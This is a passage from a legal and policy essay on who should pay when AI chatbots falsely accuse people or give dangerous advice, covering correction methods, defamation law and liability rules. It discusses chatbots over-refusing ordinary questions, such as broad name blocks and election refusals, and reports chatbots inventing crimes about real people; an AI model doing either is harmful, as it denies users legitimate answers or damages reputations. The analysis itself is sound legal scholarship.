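A newer model can be less accurate about people than an older one. The Canadian report gives OpenAI's results on a test of facts about individuals, without web access. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 70%, while gpt-oss-20b, a small model from August 2025, scored 15.5%. OpenAI also reported much lower error rates for GPT-5 on other tests, but a lower average does not prove that a model has stopped repeating a particular accusation. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive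 lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, Starbuck alleges that the falsehoods about him became much worse over time. A developer can turn every upheld complaint into a permanent test and run it for each release. With 10,000 complaints, 30 questions on each and a price of 0.2 cents per question, this would cost €600 per release.

A court would need the following records:

- the question, the full reply and the time;
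- the exact version of the model, and the instructions that the deployer gave it;
- any pages that the system retrieved, and any filters that acted on the reply;
- the number of other users who received the accusation;
- each complaint, what the company did about it, and the test results.

The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but the warfarin patient has three years to sue, so the logs could be gone by then. Keeping every conversation for three years would create a large store of private questions about health and money. A better rule would let developers delete conversations on schedule but, when a complaint arrives, require them to preserve the relevant conversations and a copy of the model.

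### The noyb complaints

OpenAI has argued that some corrections are impossible. On 29 April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because correction was not possible. noyb's timeline, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian regulator attempted conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that this was not a purely Austrian case. By January 2025 the case was with a complaints unit of the Irish regulator. noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the case as pending in late October 2026.

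noyb (2025) filed another complaint on 20 March 2025, for a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but Fortune (2025) reports that it correctly named his home town, which made it easier to believe. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI had since updated its model. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside it, and asked for an order to delete the output and retrain the model. The Irish regulator has led this case since mid-2025, and noyb still listed it as pending on 24 November 2026, after 20 months.

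The regulators may also have to decide first whether a hallucinated statement is personal data at all. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen should succeed on that test, since ChatGPT presented the murders as fact and mixed them with true details.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) shows the technical difficulty of finding one person's data in a training set. In June 2023, a person asked OpenAI for the data it held on them. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. It could search for an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The regulator treated the case as resolved nearly two years after the request, after the person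 stopped replying.

OpenAI's position has changed since 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that the company can now block individual details about a public figure without blocking everything else. A wrong date of birth seems to be a detail it could block this way. A statute should therefore require whatever correction is feasible at the time of the complaint, instead of listing methods.

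### How corrections fail

**Blocking a name** is quick but crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal. The block also stopped ChatGPT from naming anyone else called Brian Hood. Tervane might lose more customers from a complete block than from the accusation, because the chatbot could no longer recommend the firm. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, also expect name filters to fail and doubt that OpenAI could guarantee the offending words will never recur.

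Before OpenAI adds somebody to its blocklist, it must verify that the information relates uniquely to that person. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that this requirement left out people whom OpenAI could not verify, such as those with common names. A company can at least identify itself by its registration number.

**Changing the sources** means directing the system to a better page or removing a bad one. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can prompt its model to search the web when somebody asks about a person who has requested a correction. This works well for an outdated job title but may not help Tervane, because newspapers don't usually report that a firm was never fined. The regulators also noted that ChatGPT does not always search.

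Model editing changes a small number of a model's internal values to replace one fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that earlier tests had greatly overstated how well this works. Those tests fed the model the correct answer word by word while checking it. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods failed badly.

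Edits can also leave related errors in place. Roi Cohen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing* (2023) that models often fail to update facts that follow from the edited one. A chatbot that no longer says a court fined Tervane might still say that the firm lost its licence because of the fine. A 2024 experiment found that a single edit can damage a model's performance on unrelated tasks. These studies mostly used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and newer methods may do better. A developer that relies on an edit should still have to show that the edit worked on the current system and what else it changed.

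**Retraining** takes too long to be the immediate answer to a complaint. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot currently remove a person's data from a finished model, so it filters the data out of later training. This makes sense if the model learned a falsehood from a web page, but the accusation against Tervane had no source, so there is nothing false to remove. Filtering out the firm's name could make matters worse, because the next version would be trained on less information about the firm. Rewarding that version for declining to answer would be more useful.

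The best response to Tervane's complaint is probably to block the accusation at once and then add a source check for all accusations of crime. This check would also protect firms that have not complained.

Binns and Edwards describe a 2009 English judgment that Google was not the publisher of defamatory search extracts, partly because it had no easy way to stop the words from reappearing. An appeal court later accepted that Google could become a publisher after being notified, at least of blogs that it hosted. The later approach is better, because a developer that cannot stop an accusation completely can still make it much rarer.

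### Copies that the developer cannot update

Even when a developer should not face a presumption for failing to correct downloaded copies, it can help the people who use them. It can publish a corrected version, describe the kinds of error it has found and notify the companies it knows are using the model. It should not publish a list of every false accusation, because the list would repeat them.

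The company that runs the copy should be responsible for everything else. A website that compares tradespeople can receive Tervane's complaint, block the accusation and keep logs, even if it cannot retrain the model. A private user who runs the model on a laptop will probably do none of this, but far fewer people will read the accusation.

A correction made before release may not survive in downloaded copies either. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models trained to forget certain material. The models retained 21% of that material on average, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing each value less precisely. People often compress downloaded models this way to run them on cheaper computers, so the developer should test compressed versions before telling users that it has removed a falsehood.

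### False complaints

A duty to act on complaints also gives dishonest firms a way to remove true statements. Suppose a court really had fined a competitor of Tervane for forging certificates. The competitor could complain that the chatbot had invented the fine. Deleting the statement takes the developer almost no effort, while keeping it risks a lawsuit, so the developer may delete it without checking, and homeowners would lose a warning they needed.

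Experience with copyright suggests that some complaints about chatbots would be unfounded. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban and colleagues, examined a sample of automated removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. Nearly 30% were questionable, and about 4% concerned material that did not match the work allegedly infringed. Firms would usually write complaints about chatbots individually, but a firm with a bad record has a stronger motive to lie than a company with faulty software.

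Google raises a related objection against Starbuck, arguing that he deliberately misused its tools to produce the false statements (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). His lawyer denied this. Developers can check such a claim by asking the system neutral questions and searching other users' conversations for the same statements. If the statements appear only after a user has pressed for them at length, the developer has less reason to change the system.

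The Digital Services Act offers a partial model. Online platforms must suspend the processing of notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning. A rule for chatbots could also require complainants to explain why the statement is false, attach whatever evidence they have and confirm that the complaint is honest. Developers would need some protection when they decide to keep a statement:

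> A developer has acted on a complaint if it investigated within a reasonable time, it kept the statement because a reliable source supported it, and the system shows users that source.

Under this clause, the developer could keep the accusation against the competitor by linking to the court's judgment or a reliable report of it, but could not keep the one against Tervane, because the only source the chatbot gave was an article that did not exist.

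## Keeping the rule within freedom of expression

Newspapers, like developers facing complaints, have an incentive to drop true accusations along with false ones, so courts have limited defamation law. In the United States, those limits probably rule out part of the presumption of fault proposed earlier, while European law would allow most of it.

### Three American cases

Alabama's libel law in 1960 resembled one that a drafter might now write for chatbots. It presumed malice and damage, and it required the defendant to prove that the statement was true. That year The New York Times printed an advertisement appealing for money for the civil rights movement. The advertisement got several details wrong, such as how often the police had arrested Martin Luther King. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the Montgomery police, sued the newspaper for libel, and a jury awarded him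 $500,000.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned the award and held that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court extended the rule to public figures in 1967, as Levy recounts in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc*. Carelessness is not enough, because recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth. The claimant must prove those doubts with clear and convincing evidence. In *Sullivan*, the Court also called Alabama's presumption of malice "inconsistent with the federal rule". A statute that presumed a developer's mental state, as the Rhode Island bill of 2025 reportedly did, would therefore fail in suits by public figures.

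Some Supreme Court justices, notably Clarence Thomas, have criticized *Sullivan*. But in summer 2026 the Court refused to hear lawyer Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, which Techdirt's *actual malice* page describes as an attempt to overturn the rule.

A magazine falsely called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a Communist and implied that he had a criminal record. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that private individuals need not prove actual malice, and that states may set their own standard "so long as they do not impose liability without fault". Claimants who prove only carelessness must also prove actual injury. Tervane could do that through the homeowner's testimony, but a firm that cannot name a lost customer might recover nothing.

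The third case concerned the burden of proving falsity. Maurice Hepps's company franchised shops selling beer and soft drinks, and The Philadelphia Inquirer linked it to organised crime. Pennsylvania law required the newspaper to prove this was true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that a private claimant must prove falsity, at least when a newspaper publishes something of public concern. Where the evidence does not settle whether a statement is true, the majority preferred letting some false statements go unpunished to punishing true ones.

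According to Wikipedia's article on *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps*, Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, doubted that the old rule presuming falsity deterred much true speech, because claimants already had to prove fault. A statute that presumed both falsity and fault would remove that safeguard, so even his dissent gives little support to such a statute.

### Which presumptions would survive

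Losing the presumption of falsity would do little harm to Tervane's case, because it can use the court register to show that the statement was false. The presumption of fault matters more. If the developer had to persuade the court that it was careful, an undecided court would find against it on fault. That is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement in *Hepps* that the claimant must show falsity "as well as fault", even though a rebuttable presumption might seem to satisfy *Gertz* because it does not openly impose liability without fault. A weaker presumption, which disappears once the developer produces some evidence, has a better chance of being upheld.

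Inferring fault from withheld evidence is safer still. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a defamation claimant to question a broadcaster about its editorial decisions, and American courts have long been able to draw conclusions when a party disobeys a disclosure order. Point (b) of the fault clause, on withheld test results and complaint records, would therefore probably survive a free-speech challenge. Point (a), on missing impact assessments, is more doubtful because a developer that never made an assessment has withheld nothing. A jury could still treat the lack of testing as evidence of carelessness.

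Two uncertainties could help Tervane. The first is whether the same rule protects defendants outside the media, which the Supreme Court did not decide in *Hepps*. This is unlikely to help much, since the Ninth Circuit applied *Gertz* to a blogger in 2014 and would probably treat a developer no worse. The second is whether the accusation is of public concern. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had falsely told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed damages without proof of actual malice or specific losses because the report raised no public issue. The chatbot likewise gave its answer privately to one homeowner. However, forged safety certificates for gas boilers concern the public more than one builder's finances do, so a drafter should not rely on this exception.

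The warfarin patient's claim is for bodily injury, which none of these cases concerned. The main constitutional limit on a presumption in such a claim is that the presumed fact must be a reasonable inference from the proven facts. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed a railway's negligence when a train injured somebody, because the railway could remove the presumption by producing evidence. In 1929 it struck down a stronger Georgia presumption because a railway's carelessness cannot be inferred from a collision at a crossing alone. Later courts have been more lenient, but the 1929 case is a further reason to require some sign of carelessness beyond the false answer.

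American courts have also hesitated to hold publishers liable for dangerous advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable and had no duty to check the book, partly to protect the exchange of ideas. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that courts might treat software that fails to do its job similarly. A pharmacy's chatbot for checking drug combinations resembles the chart more than the encyclopedia. If the chatbot recommends ibuprofen that the pharmacy sells, the answer may also be commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect when it is misleading.

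| The law presumes | Public figure's reputation | Private claimant's reputation, on a matter of public concern | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | blocked | blocked, at least against the media | probably allowed |
| Fault, and the developer must persuade the court otherwise | blocked | probably blocked | allowed if the proven facts suggest carelessness |
| Fault, because the developer withheld evidence | cannot replace proof of actual malice | probably allowed | allowed |
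| Link between fault and output | of little use, since malice must concern the statement itself | unsettled | probably allowed |
| Damage | allowed only after proof of actual malice | allowed only after proof of actual malice | unnecessary, since the patient has hospital records |

### What European law allows

English law is much stricter with publishers. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper had made up a churchwarden called Artemus Jones and described him in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister of that name sued. The newspaper said it had never heard of him, but he kept his award of £1,750 because libel did not require intent or carelessness. The case is a fairly close precedent for an invented accusation that people take to be about a real person.

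A defendant in England must still prove that a defamatory statement is true. Someone who is not the author, editor or publisher has a defence under the Defamation Act 1996, but must show that they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect the libel, which is already close to a presumption of fault. The Defamation Act 2013 also protects defendants by requiring a business that sues to show serious financial loss. A court might or might not consider the loss of one €12,000 contract serious for a firm of fifteen people.

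German law also often requires the speaker to prove that a claim is true, as in the Munich publishers' case against Google. A speaker who pursued a legitimate interest and researched the claim carefully may have a defence even if the claim can't be proved. Presuming fault for damages would extend this approach, since speakers already have to account for their research under German law.

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, has accepted such rules within limits:

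- ***McVicar v. United Kingdom* (2002).** A journalist had accused the sprinter Linford Christie of doping. The Court allowed the English courts to make him prove it.
- ***Radio France v. France* (2004).** A station had repeated a false report about a former official's role in wartime deportations. The Court accepted a French rule that presumed the publishing director responsible for the repeated bulletins, because a director can control what the station has already broadcast.
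- ***Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005).** McDonald's had sued two campaigners over a leaflet. The Court accepted that they had to prove its truth, but found a violation because they had received no legal aid against a large company.
- ***Kasabova v. Bulgaria* (2011).** A journalist had reported bribery in school admissions. The Court again accepted a presumption of falsity, but found that the Bulgarian courts had applied it too strictly. They had in effect demanded criminal convictions as proof and had ignored how carefully she researched the story.

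*Kasabova* suggests that a presumption against a developer must leave a real chance to rebut it. The rebuttal clause proposed earlier provides that chance. An irrebuttable presumption would be riskier. *Steel and Morris* would matter most if a large company sued a volunteer who had released a free model.

The Court does not appear to have ruled on a chatbot's output. Developers could argue that a system answering millions of people needs more protection than a single journalist. One could equally argue that it needs less, since none of the developers' staff risks anything by publishing a particular sentence.

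A claimant who wins in Europe may also find it difficult to enforce the judgment in the United States. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. This hardly protects Google, which has assets in Europe that could be seized, but it could protect a small American developer that has none there.

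### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

If a chatbot's output is not constitutionally speech, *Gertz* and *Hepps* might not apply, and an American state could presume fault much as it could for a defective product. Some who favour protection start from the developer's interest as a speaker. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated the selection of posts for a social media feed as expression.

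This argument works well for a developer that trains its model to avoid taking political sides, but less well for the invented fine, because nobody at the company chose to accuse Tervane. In *Moody*, the Court did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company that leaves its decisions to AI is still expressing anything.

Other arguments start from the interests of people who read the output. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from a free-speech organisation, warns that without constitutional protection the government would have almost limitless power over what AI systems may tell users. EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. These arguments are better because they don't depend on a model meaning what it outputs. But the homeowner gained nothing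 from reading a false accusation. Readers' interests are mainly a reason to protect the true answers that a developer might withhold along with the false ones.

The opposing view treats output as the behaviour of a product. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, argued in a lawsuit that words are not speech unless a person intends to communicate something. She relied partly on an old case in which judges held that a talking cat called Blackie was not a person with constitutional rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Anika Collier Navaroli takes a similar position in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*, citing a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that describes language models as combining words without reference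 to meaning.

Tervane would have to argue, awkwardly, that the reply was a statement under defamation law but not speech under the Constitution. A developer that calls its output protected speech has a similar problem, because it can hardly also claim that nobody made a statement. Tervane's position is perhaps easier to defend, because defamation depends on how a reader would understand the words, not on whether their author meant them.

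Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote in Garcia's case that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an AEI commentary, called this unfortunate. But Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the case settled in January 2026 before any appeal court could review the question, and the Georgia court in *Walters* treated ChatGPT's reply like any publisher's speech.

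The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that it can. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI.

Whether AI output is speech may matter less for false statements than the argument suggests. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that many outputs are protected, but adds in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the law can still punish content outside the First Amendment's protection. An American drafter can therefore assume that output is speech and write a rule that satisfies *Gertz* and *Hepps*. If courts later decide that output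 is not speech, the rule will still be valid, though weaker than it needed to be.

### Whether liability makes chatbots withhold the truth

The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* predicts that developers facing broad liability will restrict their models, starting with some of the information that users find most useful. This is because developers would pay for harm from false statements but not for harm from withholding true ones. For example, the source check described earlier removed 9 false accusations per 1,000 questions. Assume that each false accusation costs a firm €5,000 and each true one saves a homeowner €3,000. If the check also removes 4 true accusations, it prevents €45,000 of harm and causes €12,000. If it removes 30 true ones, it causes €90,000 of harm, twice what it prevents. In both cases, a developer liable for false accusations saves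 €45,000 and pays nothing to homeowners who miss a warning.

There is some evidence that developers react like this. In late 2024, ChatGPT's name blocks covered Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom the chatbot had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI had not lost a defamation case by then, so fear of liability or bad publicity was apparently enough to prompt the blocks. However, OpenAI later switched to blocking individual details, which suggests that the original blocks were so broad partly because of technical limits.

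Chatbots also refuse for reasons unrelated to defamation. In 2024 Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections and candidates, even simple factual ones. Developers have continued to offer chatbots in England and Germany, where a speaker often has to prove that a statement is true. This is only weak evidence against the objection, since few people there have sued. No published study appears to isolate the effect of liability on refusals. A researcher could use one chatbot from several countries, ask it the same 1,000 questions about firms and compare how often it declines to answer, although local laws on privacy and elections would complicate the comparison.

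Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, would rely more on competition between chatbots and other sources to correct misinformation, and considers compulsory complaint procedures unnecessary. Competition may correct a wrong claim about a well-known politician, but it does not help Tervane, because no competing source reports that the firm was never fined, and the homeowner saw no reason to look for one. When someone has suffered tangible harm, Zhang would have courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents. That burden should include the loss of any true statements the precaution removes. The rebuttal clause allows for this, since it excuses a developer that had good reason not to adopt a measure.

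Henderson and colleagues also warn against broad liability, and recommend encouraging specific technical improvements. Two limits on the duty would help to encourage them. The first is to cover only claims that can be checked. In a 1990 case about a newspaper column that implied a wrestling coach had lied under oath, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before a media defendant can be liable. "A court fined Tervane in 2024" meets this test, while "Tervane is overpriced" probably does not. Under this limit, developers would have no reason to suppress customers' opinions, which homeowners often need more than court records.

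The other limit is to make developers liable only for what happens after a complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, suggests that continuing to publish false statements after learning of them might amount to actual malice, so this limit could work even for public figures. James Keene, a former FBI operative, brought such a claim against Google in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence and kept making false claims about him until at least September 2026, long after he complained. A judge let part of the case proceed that month.

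Notice gives a developer a specific sentence to investigate, so it has less reason to avoid whole subjects. But this limit leaves Tervane without compensation for the customer it lost before it could complain. In Europe, where the law does not require this limit, the presumption should also cover untested systems. An American version for defamation claims would have to be narrower:

> The claimant must prove that the system made a false statement of fact and that the developer was at fault. The court may infer fault if:
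> (a) the developer disobeyed an order to disclose test results or complaint records; or
> (b) the system repeated the statement after the developer had received evidence that it was false and had been given a reasonable time to prevent its repetition.
> A public figure must also prove actual malice.

Tervane could still use the disclosed test results to try to prove that the developer was careless before the first complaint. The clause should not apply to the warfarin patient. A pharmacy that waits for a complaint about its chatbot's advice on medicines may learn of the error only after a customer is in hospital, and the American cases on reputation do not require that delay.

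## Choosing between the presumption and other liability rules

Instead of presuming that developers are at fault for their systems' false statements, a legislature could require the claimant to prove fault, make developers pay however careful they were, shield developers from liability if they follow certain rules, or impose a duty of truthfulness that a regulator enforces. One way to compare the presumption with these alternatives is to ask whether each would lead a developer that considers only its own costs to take worthwhile precautions.

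### When a developer buys a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs €4 million a year and prevents 200 harms of €50,000 each, or €10 million in total. The developer should buy it, because it prevents far more harm than it costs. But the developer saves only the compensation it would otherwise have paid, so it buys the safeguard only if careless developers have to pay in more than 40% of cases. If they have to pay in 10% of cases, the safeguard saves the developer €1 million, and at 60% it saves €6 million.

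A presumption increases the share of claimants who win, but the developer pays only if the victim sues. The next table uses invented figures for the share of victims who sue and the share of claimants who win.

| Rule | Claimants who win | Developer's saving if 80% of victims sue | Developer's saving if 30% sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 12.5% | €1 million | €0.38 million |
| Presumption of fault | 75% | €6 million | €2.25 million |
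| Strict liability | 95% | €7.6 million | €2.85 million |
| Immunity | none | nothing | nothing |

The developer buys the safeguard under the presumption and under strict liability if 80% of victims sue, but under none of the four rules if only 30% do. The share is probably closer to 30% when the victims are small firms, because they seldom learn of the accusations against them.

The table makes ordinary fault look better than it is, because it assumes that as many victims sue under that rule as under the others. If a claim costs €10,000 to bring, a 12.5% chance of winning €50,000 is worth only €6,250, and a sensible victim does not sue. A 75% chance is worth €37,500, so a presumption can increase the number of lawsuits as well as the success rate. It does less for victims with small losses. For a firm that lost €12,000, a 75% chance is worth €9,000, which still does not cover the cost of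 the claim unless the loser pays the winner's expenses, as in much of Europe.

Economists' standard remedy when few victims sue is to increase the damages. If 30% of the 200 victims sue and three quarters of them win, 45 people receive compensation. Each would have to receive about €222,000 for the developer to pay the full €10 million. European courts generally limit compensation to the actual loss, so this remedy is mostly available in the United States, where juries can award punitive damages.

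Higher damages don't help if nobody sues. Suppose the same €10 million of harm falls on 200,000 people who lose €50 each because a chatbot exaggerates how often a boiler needs servicing. They won't sue individually, whatever the rule about proof. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026), which is about faked sexual images, proposes a remedy that could be useful here: letting courts take away a company's profits as an alternative to compensating for harm. In the boiler example, a court could take the €4 million that the developer saved by leaving out the safeguard, without adding up 200,000 losses. A regulator or a group of users would still have to bring the case.

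### When courts make mistakes

So far the example assumes that courts can recognise a careful developer. Suppose instead that a developer can reduce its chance of having to pay from 60% to 15% by spending €100,000 on an impressive but empty impact assessment. It then expects to pay €1.5 million in compensation, for a total cost of €1.6 million, so it has no reason to spend €4 million on the safeguard. A presumption that paperwork can rebut may therefore have little effect on safety, even if claimants win more often against developers that skip the paperwork.

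Courts can also wrongly hold careful developers liable. Suppose the safeguard cannot prevent another 40 harms a year, and courts wrongly make the developer pay €1.2 million in compensation for 60% of them. The developer will still buy the safeguard, because it avoids €6 million in compensation for the other 200 harms. But if a second safeguard would make its defence certain to succeed, the developer might pay €1.1 million for it to avoid the €1.2 million. If that safeguard prevents only 20 harms, worth €1 million, the purchase wastes €100,000. Under strict liability, the developer would not buy the second safeguard, because doing so would save it at most €1 million.

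The waste is larger if the second safeguard is refusing to answer, because users then lose answers and the developer doesn't bear that loss. A published standard would reduce the problem, since developers who know in advance what rate of false accusations a court will tolerate have less reason to add safeguards against an unpredictable judge.

### Strict liability and the Illinois bill

Strict liability removes the question claimants find hardest to answer, which is whether the developer took enough care. It also gives the developer a reason to consider whether to offer a feature at all. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in 1980. Under a fault rule, a developer that has bought the safeguard pays nothing for the remaining 40 harms, which total €2 million. If the feature is worth only €1.5 million a year to the developer and its users together, people would be better off without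 it, but the developer has no reason to withdraw it. Strict liability would give it a reason, because it would have to pay the €2 million.

The same reasoning counts against strict liability when users gain much more than the developer earns. If the feature brings in €1 million but is worth €5 million to users, a developer that has to pay for €2 million of harm may drop a feature worth keeping. This is probably often true of free chatbots. Developers could charge more, but many users would rather go without than pay.

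Andrea Bertolini's 2025 study for the European Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator liable to the victim. The operator could insure itself and recover its losses from whichever company caused the problem. The warfarin patient could therefore sue one company without investigating the supply contract. But if "high-risk" follows the AI Act's list, the proposal would not cover the chatbot that accused Tervane.

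Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, also prefer liability to detailed rules set in advance, though not necessarily strict liability. Writing while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, they called a draft requirement for complete and error-free training data unrealistic. They argued that companies would find ways around rules about specific actions, whereas liability for bad outcomes lets a company choose how to avoid those outcomes.

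They divide liability according to the source of the data problem and whether the company keeps updating the system. For a parking garage's licence-plate reader, the developer should be liable if a country changes its plates and the software can no longer read them, and the garage should be liable if somebody gets in with a fake plate. For a chatbot that changes continuously, the developer should be liable for gaps in the data that nobody caused deliberately, such as a language with little text online. The developer and deployer should be jointly liable when people manipulate the chatbot's data, as a competitor would by planting a page about Tervane.

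Kretschmer and colleagues would let developers escape liability only if they sufficiently disclose their inputs. Like a presumption, this rule makes a developer disclose information to defend itself. Disclosure is less suitable as a complete defence, however, because a developer could disclose all its training data and still have done nothing about invented accusations.

The clearest recent example of strict liability for chatbots is the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill (HB5044) that Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz filed in February 2026. It would treat chatbots as products and make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care". Anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot would count as a provider, so the warfarin patient could sue both the pharmacy and the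 developer. A successful claimant would also recover legal fees, which would make small claims more worthwhile.

The bill defines a "user" as any natural person and does not expressly require that person to have used the chatbot. A self-employed installer might therefore qualify, but Tervane would not because it is a company. The homeowner's claim would probably fail because Illinois courts have generally refused compensation for purely financial loss in product liability claims since a 1982 case about a grain tank. The bill does not specify whether it changes that rule. According to Vandalia Radio, the bill does not define harm, although a deputy attorney general told legislators that the office had seen real harm from false information.

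EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, testified in favour of HB5044 and explains that the bill's text comes from the liability section of the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The model bill also limits the use of chat logs for advertising and prohibits chatbots from claiming they can give qualified medical or legal advice. It compares chatbots to chargers that start fires and airbags that fail to open. The comparison suits the warfarin answer reasonably well, but it suits the Tervane reply less well because the harm there is reputational rather than physical.

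Other supporters of strict liability are concerned with much larger harms. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would spare claimants from proving negligence or a defect, but only for catastrophic harm caused by the most advanced models. The institute argues that this would encourage developers to make models safe before release. Another, less drastic model bill from the institute would classify such models as products under ordinary state law. Neither bill would do much for a claimant whose reputation has been damaged.

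### The industry's case for fault

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, opposed HB5044 in testimony on 1 May. It argued that liability should depend on whether a company was negligent or dishonest, so that companies that test their products properly can invest with confidence. It said Illinois negligence and fraud law already applies this standard, and that lawmakers could amend that law if they found specific gaps.

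NetChoice's main objection to strict liability is that an AI system, unlike a brake pad, changes after release, and its output depends on what users type. A developer cannot predict every failure, but a brake pad manufacturer cannot predict which pad will crack either, and it can still estimate how many will. A developer can likewise measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous answers about warfarin. Most of the changes after release are also the developer's own updates, which it can test before introducing them.

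The objections to the bill's wording are better. NetChoice points out that HB5044 does not explain when a chatbot "causes" an injury if the user misused it or ignored a warning. Courts might apply the usual product liability defences, because the bill refers to other product liability actions, but the bill could easily say so expressly. NetChoice also fears that the definition of a chatbot could include search results, playlist descriptions and spoken driving directions. The definition requires a chatbot to simulate a conversation, which a playlist description hardly does, but Google's AI Overviews are a harder case.

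The testimony does not explain how an injured user would prove negligence without the company's files. Its fairness argument is weaker against a presumption than against strict liability, because a developer that can show it was careful wins under a presumption. That developer must still pay for its defence, which small companies can reasonably object to.

Ordinary fault liability can work well when a deployer's chatbot misstates the deployer's own rules. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded a passenger C$650.88 in damages because Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. The tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The passenger did not need test files, because the correct rule was on another page of the same website. Tervane and the patient cannot so simply compare what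 the company knew with what its chatbot told people.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes applying a human standard without those files, by making a company liable for advice that would have made a human adviser liable. If a chatbot told a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, the company would be liable unless a competent pharmacist could have made the same mistake, however many tests the company had run.

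MacCarthy's rule is attractive for medicines and law, where professional standards already exist. It also counters the argument that disclaimers should protect developers. MacCarthy imagines a car manufacturer warning drivers not to rely on its brakes because they sometimes fail, which nobody would accept as a defence. But the comparison with a human is less helpful when no human would have attempted the task. A person asked about Tervane would have looked it up or admitted to knowing nothing, so almost any invented accusation would fail the test, which brings the rule close to strict liability in such cases.

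### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

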